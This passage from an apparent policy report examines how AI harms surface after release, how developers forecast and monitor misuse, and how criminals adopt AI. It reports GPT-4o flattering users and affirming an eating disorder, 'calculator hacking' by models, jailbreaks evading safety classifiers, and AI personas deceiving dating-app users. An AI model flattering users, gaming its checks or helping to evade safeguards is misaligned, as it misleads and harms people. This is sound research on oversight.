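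Experience with GPT-3 also led OpenAI to change a safeguard. The company had limited the length of the model's output because it had in mind people who write long misleading articles. A pilot study of longer texts then showed that the limits had little effect on policy violations, and OpenAI came to believe that short posts amplifying misleading content might be the greater danger. It got the evidence about the limits by running a study, not from release alone.

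OpenAI's account is persuasive evidence of misuse it had not expected, but weaker evidence that the misuse it did expect was rare. OpenAI published no counts by type, and the hundreds of actors are only the ones it caught. Spam for a miracle cure is easy to recognise in a log, but a competent influence operation may look like ordinary copywriting, and its effects appear on other companies' websites. OpenAI asked what kinds of incident it might still be missing.

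### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of a problem that tests missed and release revealed is sycophancy in an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One rewarded the model during training for the kind of answers users had marked with a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

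Before release, OpenAI ran the model through its standard test sets, and the results generally looked good. It then gave the update to a few users, who seemed to like it. OpenAI's safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test in the release process measured it. Some expert testers who tried the model by hand said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers instead.

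The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon reported that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea they put to it, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes it supporting delusions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites Bloomberg for a case in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating it, and ChatGPT supplied them.

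OpenAI monitored feedback and early use over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, which removed much of the effect. On Monday it started restoring the previous version. Free users had it back overnight and paying users were due to follow later on Tuesday, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. A company probably could not recall a physical product from that many people within four days of finishing its release.

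This is strong support for iterative deployment, though an earlier small release had given a misleading result. That trial measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. A larger trial with the same measure would presumably have given the same wrong result with more confidence. Wide release added users who compared their experiences in public and complained about things OpenAI was not measuring.

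A test written before release could also have caught the failure that wide use exposed. OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promising to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the metrics look good. Staff discussions and testers' unease had already given the company warning before the launch.

Writing the right test would still have required knowing what people now used ChatGPT for. OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons was how many people had come to rely on it for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year before and had not been a main focus of its safety work. Tests based on how people used ChatGPT in 2024 would have been out of date by then. Four days of complaints could reveal the model's tone, but not whether months of flattery make people emotionally dependent.

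Developers can sometimes learn from use without releasing a model to the public. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks exposed failures that the company's tests had missed, and that the company paused access while it improved its tests and safeguards.

### Forecasting failures before release

If developers can predict from a small sample what wide use will reveal, they have less reason to find out by exposing the public to risk. Several groups have tried to make such predictions, with some success.

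In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, extrapolate from requests that have not yet caused a visible failure. A model may refuse a dangerous request nine times but answer it on the thousandth attempt, so each request has its own probability of producing a bad answer. The researchers estimate this probability for every request in a small test set and look at the highest ones. The highest probability rises in a regular way as the number of requests grows, and they extend this trend to estimate it for a larger set.

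Forecasts about misuse that used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true risk 86 percent of the time. Across all the settings tested, forecasts of the worst request were too low about a third of the time, which is the more dangerous kind of error. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a forecast within it can still distinguish a failure that will probably never occur from one that will occur every day. The method assumes that people will send the same kinds of request after release as testers sent before it. The experiments also covered increases in the number of requests of at most a thousandfold, whereas popular models handle billions of requests.

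Angell and colleagues measure rare failures with a tenth to a twentieth as many samples as ordinary testing needs. They alter a model so that it misbehaves more often, collect its bad answers, and weight each one by how likely the original model was to write it. With this method, 500 samples can be enough to measure a failure rate of one in 10,000. However, the tester needs access to the model's parameters, which outsiders do not have for most leading models.

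In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) cut the number of runs they needed by a factor of up to 156 by concentrating on the inputs where errors cluster. In one family of school mathematics problems, 82 percent of a model's mistakes occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. But they knew every form the question could take, and nobody has such a list for the requests of a hundred million people. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate artificial prompts instead, and warn that the resulting probabilities do not estimate how often a failure will happen in deployment.

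Producing realistic examples of a rare failure is even harder. *PosteriorBench* (2026), a benchmark for this task, found that no earlier training method beat simply sampling until some real examples appear and then training a model to imitate them.

OpenAI's approach, which it calls deployment simulation, tests a new model on real conversations. Williams and colleagues took conversations with an existing model from users who allowed this use of their data, and cut each one off after a user message. The new model then wrote the next reply, and AI graders counted the failures. After release, the researchers repeated the count on real conversations with the new model. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations in total, with models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4.

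OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares the simulation with the company's existing tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before. In 13 cases where both methods gave a prediction and the true rate of a behavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction of the change right 12 times and the existing tests 7 times. The simulation's predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5. In its worst error for GPT-5.4, it predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulation and the live product, which engineers can probably reduce.

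A tougher baseline is to assume that a new model will fail exactly as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than this baseline in only 11 of 20 categories, and its average score was no better. It did beat the baseline in 8 of the 11 categories where the failure rate changed substantially. A warning is most useful in those categories, but a developer can identify them only after release.

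The simulation can also uncover new kinds of failure. Applied in retrospect to GPT-5.1, it would have exposed calculator hacking before release. This is encouraging, but it is only one example, and the failure was fairly common. OpenAI does not expect the simulation to measure failures rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure just below that limit would still occur almost 500 times a day on a service handling 100 million messages daily, so wide use still has an advantage over the simulation in revealing failures this rare.

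The method also depends on earlier releases, because it replays conversations that users had with the previous model. Iterative deployment is working here much as OpenAI says it should. But the previous model lacked the new one's abilities, and Williams and colleagues caution that their results do not show that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do.

Developers hold most of the conversations that such a forecast needs. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried using WildChat instead, a public collection of chats that volunteers shared in 2023 and 2024. The predictions were within a factor of about three on average for recent models. In the categories most closely tied to agents (systems that carry out tasks with tools), the errors were about 37 times larger than in the rest. An outside evaluator could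 therefore learn a fair amount about chatbots this way, but much less about agents.

### The kind of harm that release catches quickly

GPT-4o's flattery had almost every feature that makes a harm easy to catch after release. It was frequent, appeared within a few messages, and was visible on the screen. Users could trace it to ChatGPT, which had changed that week. OpenAI could restore the old model, although that did not undo any decisions users had already made because of the flattery.

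Wide use is most likely to reveal harms that are frequent, appear quickly, happen within the conversation and can be traced to the model. Whether a failure is frequent enough depends on the total amount of use, so a one-in-a-million failure qualifies on a very large service but not on a specialised one with a few thousand customers. If an injury takes a year to develop, a weekend of use will not reveal it, even with 500 million users. If the harm happens outside the conversation, as when somebody buys a useless medicine after reading AI-written spam, the person harmed may never have used the model and has no reason to complain to its developer. Harm is also harder to trace when people use several AI systems, or when it grows gradually over many updates instead of starting in a particular week.

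## Who sees the evidence: developers' control of usage and misuse data

Any regulator could read about ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 because users complained about it in public. Most of what wide use reveals is harder to see because it is in usage data, the records of what people and programs ask an AI system to do and what it does in response. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, list what only the companies can examine: logs of users' conversations, reports of safety incidents, the data used to adjust the models, and internal measurements. They argue that without these, outsiders can hardly check what a company tells them about safety.

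### From a conversation to a finding

Suppose a fraudster asks a chatbot to write advertisements for fake jobs to collect applicants' passport details. A regulator will learn of this from the developer only if the conversation gets through several stages inside the company.

Regulators can see usage and misuse data only if the developer keeps it. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the privacy policies that six large American developers had in force in May 2025 and found that some keep consumers' chats indefinitely. Business customers' terms often set stricter limits on retention.

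Software then has to pick the conversation out. Nobody can read millions of chats a day, so developers use classifiers, programs that look for signs of prohibited use. A fake job advertisement reads much like a real one, so the classifier may well miss it. OpenAI's 2024 description of its process, which Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) quote in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, also mentions staff who look into unusual patterns in API traffic. (An API is the interface through which other companies' software uses a model.)

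Human reviewers then check the conversations that a classifier flags, and most of these are innocent. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is fraudulent, and the classifier catches 90 percent of those but also flags one honest conversation in 1,000. Out of ten million conversations, it will flag 900 fraudulent ones and about 10,000 honest ones. A company that wants to find more fraud has to pay people to read many harmless conversations, such as ordinary job advertisements.

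If a reviewer thinks the case is serious, an investigator studies what the account has been doing and how. Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes this work on its *Threat Intelligence* page. Leads come from its detection tools, its enforcement staff, "intelligence partners" and public sources. The investigators ban the accounts involved and, where the evidence allows, try to identify the person behind them. A ban stops the fraudster from using Claude, but Anthropic can then no longer see what the fraudster does.

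Anthropic then uses the findings to improve its classifiers, policies and safeguards. It also shares the findings with governments, partners and the public "when relevant", and the company decides what is relevant unless the law requires it to report. Developers also publish threat reports, which describe malicious use they have found and stopped. These reports include only the cases that somebody logged, flagged, investigated and thought worth publishing.

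### Studying conversations without reading them

Investigations deal with suspicious accounts. To learn what other users are doing, Anthropic built Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), which uses language models to analyse conversations so that no person has to read them.

*CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from this kind of analysis, describes the steps. One model reduces each chat to a short description, such as the user's request. A second converts the descriptions into numbers so that the system can group similar ones into clusters. A third summarizes each cluster, and a fourth grades how well the summary protects privacy from 1 to 5, where 1 means it contains names or other direct identifiers. The system also discards clusters with too few chats or users, for example fewer than 50 chats.

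Anthropic published findings from one million consumer conversations. The most common uses were coding, writing and research, and people writing in Japanese discussed elder care unusually often, according to the abstract reproduced in Empirical Economics of AI. Anthropic also used its Clio tool to find coordinated abuse and to watch for unexpected problems when it launched new features.

Clio can find patterns of use without anyone deciding in advance what to look for. *What LLM Users Want*, a news summary of the work, reports that Clio exposed a large number of users who had found ways around Anthropic's safety classifier for sexual role-play. Clio also found groups of conversations that the classifier had flagged wrongly or missed. A company that relied only on its classifier would have had no sign of the missed conversations.

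The privacy rule limits what such an analysis can find, though. If the sample is one million conversations and each cluster must contain at least 50, the analysis omits any pattern that occurs in fewer than one conversation in 20,000. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, a pattern could occur almost 5,000 times daily and still be missing from the published summary. Anthropic can take a larger sample or lower the minimum for its own purposes, but a regulator reading the summary can't.

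OpenAI's equivalent, a working paper that its economists wrote with David Deming of Harvard, is larger. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* summarises the results from 1.5 million conversations, which automated tools categorised without researchers reading them. Three-quarters of conversations were about practical guidance, finding information or writing. About 30 percent of consumer use was for work. Users asked for information or advice in 49 percent of messages, wanted a task done in 40 percent, and expressed themselves, for instance by reflecting or playing, in 11 percent. Among users whose first names suggested a gender, the share with feminine names rose from 37 percent in January 2024 to 52 percent in July 2025.

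OpenAI publishes usage data regularly. Its *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October, covers messages sent between July 2024 and September 2026. In its *2026Q1 update*, OpenAI invites researchers to download the figures.

These facts about adoption are useful, and nobody outside OpenAI could have produced them at this scale, but they reveal very little about harm. A request for medical advice counts as "asking" whether the answer was sound or dangerous. The announcement focuses on economic value and gives no rate for misuse or injury, although OpenAI could presumably estimate some of these rates by sorting conversations in the same way. The data also exclude business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding product, so coverage is weakest for the agents whose failures outsiders already find hardest to predict.

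Anthropic's work had a similar gap at first. Strauss and colleagues complained in 2025 that Clio covered people using Anthropic's own app but not businesses using the API. Anthropic's follow-up later that year, on the economic tasks people carry out with Claude, also covered business use.

### Three kinds of information in different hands

Even complete access to a chatbot's logs would give a regulator only part of the evidence. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of information about AI systems in use.

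| Information | Examples | Who tends to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Model integration and usage | Which industries use a model, in which regions, and how heavily | The host, meaning the company whose servers run the model |
| Application usage | What people do with a particular product, and which tools the AI can operate | The company that makes the product |
| Impacts and incidents | Injuries, near-misses, changes in employment or income | Nobody in particular: victims, employers, hospitals, statistical offices, journalists |

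For ChatGPT, OpenAI builds the model, runs it and makes the application, so it holds the first two kinds. Other arrangements divide them between companies. The French developer Mistral built Mistral Large, which Microsoft hosts on its own servers and sells to companies that make applications. The language-learning company Duolingo has a product that uses OpenAI's GPT-4, so Duolingo sees what learners do with it. OpenAI also processes that data, but its business customers expect confidentiality, which limits how it can use the data.

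Stein and colleagues argue that the three kinds of evidence are most useful when combined. They give the example of a few AI systems that screen job applications for many employers. If one of them gives lower scores to applicants with certain names, the same people may lose out repeatedly. The host can see that it gets a lot of traffic from recruitment companies, the company that makes the screening software can see the scores, and a rejected applicant knows only that they didn't get an interview. None of them has enough information to establish discrimination or measure its scale. The US Food and Drug Administration combines population-wide data on medicines with the observations of individual doctors, which helps it decide when to add a warning or withdraw a drug.

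### What the logs leave out

Developers can't hand over records of all use, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on a private computer, where the developer can't monitor its use. This gap is narrowed by the many people who run open-weight models on servers rented from a cloud company, which still acts as a host. Stein and colleagues locate the main difficulty in privately owned hardware, where the hosts are small and scattered. Criminals have an obvious reason to prefer such hardware if they want to hide what they are doing.

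Developers of business software also lack some usage data, even though they know who their customers are. Wan and colleagues report that IBM and Writer, which both sell models to companies, say they lack important information about how intensively those companies use the models and for what purposes.

Other customers have agreements that require the developer to delete their conversations as soon as it has answered them. Banks, hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want this. A classifier can still examine a request as it passes and block it, but an investigator who learns of a new kind of fraud in June cannot look for it in May's traffic. This matters especially for slow harms, because nobody knows at the time which records will matter later.

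Splitting a project between several providers also hides misuse from each developer's logs. A fraudster might use one company's model to write the job advertisements, another's to build the website and a third's to translate the replies. Each developer would then have a record of something that thousands of honest people also do. The companies could find the pattern by comparing records, but they are competitors, and the records contain their customers' private information.

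The largest gap in developers' data is what happens after a conversation ends. A log may show that somebody asked how much of a medicine to take, but not whether they took it. It may show that a student asked for an essay every week for a year, but not whether the student can still write one. Sometimes users return to complain, as did the person whose spreadsheet lost its rows. Otherwise, developers can search the news and public forums for reports of harm, but they have little advantage there over anyone else.

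### What a count of banned accounts measures

Given these gaps, it is tempting to fall back on a number that developers do have, the accounts they ban. If M is the number of abusive accounts, d is the share of them that the company detects, and F is the number of honest accounts it bans by mistake, then

bans = dM + F.

The number of accounts a company bans depends on how much of the misuse it detects, as well as on how much misuse there is. Suppose a service has 10,000 abusive accounts one year, detects 10 percent of them, and bans those 1,000 without banning anyone by mistake. The next year the number of abusive accounts falls to 8,000, but the company doubles its investigations team and detects 20 percent, so it bans 1,600. Bans have risen by 60 percent even though the number of abusive accounts has fallen by 20 percent.

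Counts of banned accounts are a poor way to compare misuse across companies. A developer that bans nobody may have honest customers or may not be looking for misuse, and a regulator that punishes high ban counts gives every company a reason to look less. A fraudster who has ten accounts banned is also counted ten times.

A company could estimate M by reviewing a random sample of accounts as well as those its classifier flags. If reviewers checked 100,000 randomly chosen accounts and found 50 abusive ones, the estimated rate would be one in 2,000, regardless of the classifier's accuracy. Random review is expensive when abuse is rare, and reviewers will still miss careful criminals whose requests look ordinary.

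Another way to estimate the number of abusive accounts is to compare two independent searches, as ecologists do to count fish. If a classifier finds 1,000 abusive accounts, outside tips identify 200, and 50 accounts appear on both lists, then the classifier has found a quarter of the tipped accounts. If that share holds generally, there are about 4,000 abusive accounts. The estimate will be too low if both searches tend to catch the same careless users, which seems likely.

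Both methods need information that companies rarely publish. *Who Evaluates AI’s Social Impacts* (2025) notes that only developers can report with authority on the labour behind content moderation, which partly determines d. People interviewed for that study described such disclosures as a low priority unless they helped sell the product or satisfied a regulation. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) found that developers report child sexual abuse material, but nobody outside the companies knows how common other kinds of misuse are.

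### How much the companies disclose

The most systematic measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have compiled since 2023. ("Foundation model" means a large general-purpose model.) The index gives developers one point for each of 100 pieces of information they make public. In the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies. The average was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

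Companies earned an average of 25 percent of the points for usage data and 29 percent for impact, which covers who uses the models and in what products. Usage data was the lowest-scoring category outside the section on how companies build their models. No company gave detailed statistics on how much people used its main model.

The fall from 58 to 40 exaggerates the change because the index covered different companies in the two years. Four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney, averaged less than 22 points. For the nine companies in both editions, the published scores imply a fall from about 55 to about 49. About two-thirds of the headline drop therefore comes from the change in companies covered.

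Some of the remaining six points may reflect who wrote the reports. In 2024 all nine companies prepared their own, which let them add information they had never published. In 2025 Anthropic and Mistral did not, so the researchers compiled reports for them from public sources. The seven companies that wrote their own reports both times lost only about two points on average, because big gains at IBM and Writer offset most of the losses at the other five. But declining to write a report is itself a sign of waning interest. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, reports that 74 percent of companies agreed to submit one in 2024 and 30 percent in 2025.

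The questions also changed. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, 36 were altered, and only 9 stayed the same. The researchers deliberately made several indicators stricter, so a company that disclosed exactly what it had before could lose points. Four of the five indicators on usage data were new, as were six of the seven on impact. The index is therefore good evidence that usage was opaque in 2025, but it provides almost no evidence on whether usage had become more opaque.

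Disclosures that companies have withdrawn are better evidence of decline. In 2024, OpenAI said it enforced its rules through classifiers, reviewers, warnings, suspensions and bans. Wan and colleagues looked for an equivalent description in the documentation for o3, OpenAI's main model in 2025, and found little more than a remark that the model can refuse to generate a prohibited image.

A high score doesn't always mean that useful evidence exists, either. Under the 2025 rules, a company can generally earn the point by stating that it lacks a piece of information and naming whoever has it. IBM and Writer scored well on usage and impact even though they told the researchers how much they did not know about their customers. Their candor is admirable, but a regulator would still have to ask the customers for the missing information.

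No later edition seems to have appeared. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) repeats the finding that transparency declined in 2025, without a new measurement. In 2026, the non-profit Partnership on AI published a separate assessment of 13 developers, based on more than 150 documents. It concluded that the public knows more than ever about how people use AI and about possible effects on jobs, but does not know how common harms and serious incidents are. It also observed that new laws and voluntary commitments increasingly provide for private disclosure. Some governments may therefore know more than the public record suggests.

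### Reasons for secrecy

Privacy is the most serious objection to opening the logs. In a survey of ChatGPT users, *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) found that 47 percent had used it for advice on health and wellness, 35 percent for personal finances and 27 percent for mental health support. *PrivacySIM* (2026), which reuses data from 300 American ChatGPT users, reports that their views on sharing chat histories depended heavily on who would receive the chats and why. Consent and anonymity made sharing more acceptable, but did not fully overcome people's objections to a particular recipient and purpose. Someone who would let a university study anonymous chats about depression might reasonably refuse to let a government department do the same.

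Anonymity is also hard to achieve, because people identify themselves by describing their jobs, families and illnesses, and deleting names does not remove that.

Still, developers use these conversations extensively themselves. King and colleagues found that all six companies appeared to train their models on users' chats by default, and that four appeared to include children's chats. This weakens the suggestion that outsiders are denied access for privacy reasons, though it doesn't entitle them to read the chats. Privacy also doesn't explain why companies withhold aggregate figures, such as the number of people who review flagged conversations or the share of traffic the company does not retain, since these contain no information about any individual user.

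Security is a good reason to withhold some details. An exact account of how one criminal evaded a classifier would help the next one, and Stein and colleagues accept that sharing information about misuse needs coordination for this reason. But this concern applies mainly to publication, and a company could give a regulator the same details in confidence.

Developers most likely withhold usage totals for commercial reasons. Competitors could use figures broken down by industry or region to find customers. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic's entry in the index describes the information as proprietary and cites competitive advantage. Google mentions trade secrets and the risk that others could reverse-engineer its models. Evidence of harm can also be used in a lawsuit. Strauss and colleagues argue that the companies best placed to notice problems have financial and reputational reasons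 to play them down.

Confidential reporting would address much of the commercial objection to sharing this data. Britain's Office for National Statistics already receives aggregated data from payment companies, and Stein and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI. They also warn that where governments have promised companies full confidentiality, commercial interests have sometimes conflicted with public safety. Confidentiality makes it harder for outsiders to correct a regulator's mistakes, because the regulator cannot publish what it knows.

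### The access researchers have

The easiest way for an independent researcher to study real conversations is to download the statistics that a developer chooses to publish, such as OpenAI's. These are already sorted into the developer's categories. The researcher can analyse them but cannot search the underlying messages to answer a different question.

Researchers can also get access to usage data by working for a developer or alongside one. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) analyses Microsoft's proprietary conversation data with approval from Microsoft's own research ethics board. Strauss and colleagues say that academic partnerships usually come with tight restrictions and that the company often has to approve publication.

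Researchers can also collect conversations from volunteers. WildChat, the public collection that Sheahan and Carroll used for their predictions, contains chats from people who agreed to share them in return for free access to a chatbot. Its latest version covers April 2023 to July 2025. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) drew 37,845 conversations from it. Unlike OpenAI's statistics, WildChat shows full conversations, but it predates the models now in use by more than a year, and people who accept its terms may not be typical users.

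*How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, obtained data closer to what developers have. Researchers recruited people through an online work platform and asked them to export their complete ChatGPT histories. A program in each person's browser removed names and contact details before upload. Other academics can apply to use part of the data if they agree not to identify anyone. Complete histories let researchers follow one person over months, which matters for harms that build up slowly. The method doesn't require the developer's permission, but it works only as long as the developer lets users export their data.

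Strauss and colleagues want to go further and give approved researchers structured access to records from live systems, with legal protection for companies that provide it. They examined 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from leading companies and universities. Only 4 percent of the companies' papers and 6 percent of the universities' dealt with high-stakes areas of deployment such as medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation. Lack of data cannot fully explain these low shares, since the companies have the data and their share was lower.

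Volunteers can tell researchers a lot about ordinary use, and perhaps about dependence or bad advice, but much less about deliberate misuse. Scammers who write fake job advertisements are unlikely to donate their conversations, so outsiders depend on what developers publish, on victims, and on the police for evidence of misuse.

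## How criminals learn to use AI, and how long it takes

Volunteers' chat histories contain little about crime, but criminals also discuss their work with each other, often on forums that anybody can join. Researchers who read those forums found little serious disruption from AI up to the end of 2025. Anthropic, using its own logs, reported misuse that grew more dangerous over much of 2025 and into 2026. To judge whether limited harm soon after a release is evidence that serious harm won't follow, a regulator has to decide how far to trust each account and know roughly how long criminals take to turn a new tool into a business.

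### From a new tool to a criminal business

An AI model may be able to write a convincing fraudulent email on the day it is released. But before a wave of fraud can follow, criminals must find a use that pays better than their existing method, adapt the tools to it, build a service around them, recruit people to do what the software cannot, and turn the proceeds into money they can spend.

Anderson, Clayton and colleagues (2021), in *Silicon den*, treat cybercriminals as entrepreneurs with much the same problems as the founders of any technology company. Their model has six stages, which might look like this for a fraudster with a chatbot:

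1. Preconditions: something makes the crime possible, such as a chatbot that writes fluently in the victim's language.
2. Barriers to entry: the fraudster needs certain skills and resources to begin, including an account that the developer does not close at once.
3. Pathways to scale: the fraudster finds a way to go from one victim to thousands, perhaps by selling the method to other criminals as a service.
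4. Bottlenecks: some part of the business refuses to grow with the rest. There may be too few bank accounts to receive the money.
5. Weak defence: banks, platforms and police are absent, or something prevents them from responding well.
6. Saturation: competing fraudsters run short of victims, returns fall, and growth stops.

A better model mostly helps criminals get started and scale up. It helps much less with cashing out, which is where many criminal businesses get stuck. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) cites research that traced purchases made through spam and found that a handful of banks processed the vast majority. Spammers could replace a website far more easily than one of those banks. A gang that can send ten times as many emails still has the same number of ways to collect the money.

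People and money are also constraints. Lusthaus (2025) describes an industry of coders, entrepreneurs, managers, street criminals and protectors, some of whom work in groups that resemble firms. These groups cannot raise money from investors, so they have to pay for new products out of profits. The *Silicon den* researchers' summary on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper compares this to running a technology start-up with "the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall".

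Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, gives an idea of how long criminals take to exploit a new technology. August et al. (2025) date its rise to 2013, when CryptoLocker became the first major strain to combine strong encryption with demands for cryptocurrency. Ten years later, in 2023, ransom payments reached an estimated $1.1 billion. This growth depended on cryptocurrency becoming easy to use, which gave the gangs a way to collect the ransoms.

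### What criminals tell each other about AI

The largest study of criminals' own discussions is *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, March 2026). The researchers searched a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They found 97,895 threads that matched AI-related search terms and had begun between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 10 December 2025, and they read more than 3,200 of these closely. About 600 came from random samples, half of them spread across topics. An AI model selected the rest because they seemed to be about coding with AI.

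Criminals mainly adopted AI in businesses that already ran on automation and earned little per item. They filled websites with generated text to attract advertising money, ran social media bots and sold hastily made e-books. Some used generated text, pictures and cloned voices in romance scams. One seller offered fake nude pictures of real women for a dollar each. Most of these schemes still took a lot of human work, because platforms penalise content and accounts that look automated.

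Hughes and colleagues found much less in hacking. Skilled programmers saved some time on ordinary coding, as programmers in legitimate jobs do. Beginners gained little, because they could already download ready-made scripts and could not tell what was wrong with a chatbot's code. Chatbots advertised as built for crime drew great interest, but few people described using them successfully. The apparent developers of one admitted that anyone could get the same results from ChatGPT with a well-known jailbreak, a prompt that makes a model ignore its safeguards. Almost nobody discussed using AI agents to run servers or to cash out.

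Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, came to a similar view from a smaller sample of 163 conversations from January to July 2025. Some were on more exclusive forums, which admit only people whom members have invited or vetted. The researchers applied Everett Rogers's theory of how innovations spread, in which a person hears of an innovation, forms an opinion of it, decides whether to adopt it, puts it to use, and then confirms or reverses the decision. They place criminal use of AI at a stage of "experimental curiosity", with real expertise limited to a small core of innovators.

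Distrust was slowing everyone else's adoption of AI. Forum members mentioned 27 AI products made for crime, but only six came up more than twice, and buyers suspected many were scams or contained back doors through which the seller could rob them. Experienced members warned that OpenAI and Anthropic monitor conversations and cooperate with the police. But interest was growing, and in March 2025 an elite forum opened an AI section after members complained they were falling behind.

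Neither study can show much about organised crime or states. Hughes and colleagues deliberately left both out, and used forums that anyone can join. A group with a profitable method also has good reason to keep it secret. Dupont and colleagues add that an unknown number of the people posting are security analysts pretending to be criminals.

Hughes and colleagues argue that if AI had brought real gains, a market in tools and tutorials would normally have appeared on the forums. This argument is persuasive for methods that thousands of small-time criminals could buy, but less so for a gang that employs its own programmers. In one case from their own data, silence was also probably a sign of success. Threads about generating articles for spam websites peaked early and then steadily declined, and Hughes and colleagues suspect that people stopped discussing the method because it had started to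 work.

### What Anthropic found on its own service

A developer can observe groups that never post on a forum if those groups use its models. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding points for the threat the user posed, how much Claude had contributed, and the actual or potential damage. The score measures how worrying a case is and does not predict whether an attack would succeed.

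The share of accounts with a risk score of medium or higher rose from 33.5 percent in the first six months to 56.1 percent in the second. Most users wanted help with preparation, and 69 percent used Claude to develop tools such as malware. Over the year, requests shifted somewhat from building tools towards finding and extracting information inside networks that the user had apparently already entered. A user's technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the risk score, so the highest-risk accounts did not always belong to the most skilled users.

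Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so these accounts were a selected group. They accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. There were about 50 riskier accounts for every 100 low-risk ones in the first half of the year, and 128 in the second. If the mix of offenders had stayed the same, Anthropic would have had to become about two and a half times better at finding and documenting riskier accounts, relative to low-risk ones, to produce the whole change.

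That is a big improvement for six months, though possible for a company that was building new detection systems. The typical account used 16 distinct techniques in both halves of the year, which suggests that investigators were not simply recording more about each user. So some of the rise probably reflects real change. But Guru and colleagues also conclude that the number of attackers using AI is growing, and a percentage from a selected sample cannot establish that.

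Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report published in September, covers cases that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In November 2025, Anthropic had described a suspected state-sponsored campaign that used an AI agent to carry out many stages of an attack. The new report's main finding about hacking is that, by September 2026, the company had found the same method in every class of attacker it investigated, including a lone activist who attacked European political parties and media organisations in the spring. Public software now provides much of what the attackers in the earlier campaign had to build.

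The method had passed from a state-backed team to an individual within about half a year of Anthropic's first account of it. Ransomware grew far more slowly, but the comparison is loose because a technique can spread widely before it makes anyone much money. People still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen. Criminals who wanted money still had to get it through extortion, theft or the sale of data.

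In one fraud case, a China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps. It advertised the service as fully human, but about three-quarters of the profiles were AI personas. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas talked with at least 25,000 people. The studio paid real people to make occasional video calls so that users would believe the profiles were real. In 2025 Anthropic had found a smaller, related operation, a bot that wrote dating messages for other scammers.

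All the misuse in the September report involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, except for one case of illicit distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). Anthropic found no other misuse of Fable, its most capable generally available model, or of the Mythos models, which the general public cannot use. Stronger safeguards probably explain some of this. Criminals may also have had less time to adapt to the newer models, or may not have needed them because the older ones were good enough. Anthropic can also report only the misuse it detects.

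### Why the two pictures differ

| Source | Period | Whom it covers | How cases were chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dupont and colleagues | January to July 2025 | Members of open and vetted forums | Relevant threads from an AI-assisted search |
| Hughes and colleagues | November 2022 to December 2025 | Members of open forums | Keyword search, then random and targeted samples |
| Guru and colleagues | March 2025 to March 2026 | Banned Claude users | Accounts with enough detail to classify |
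| Anthropic | December 2025 to August 2026 | States, criminals, companies and activists using Claude | The most notable and novel cases |

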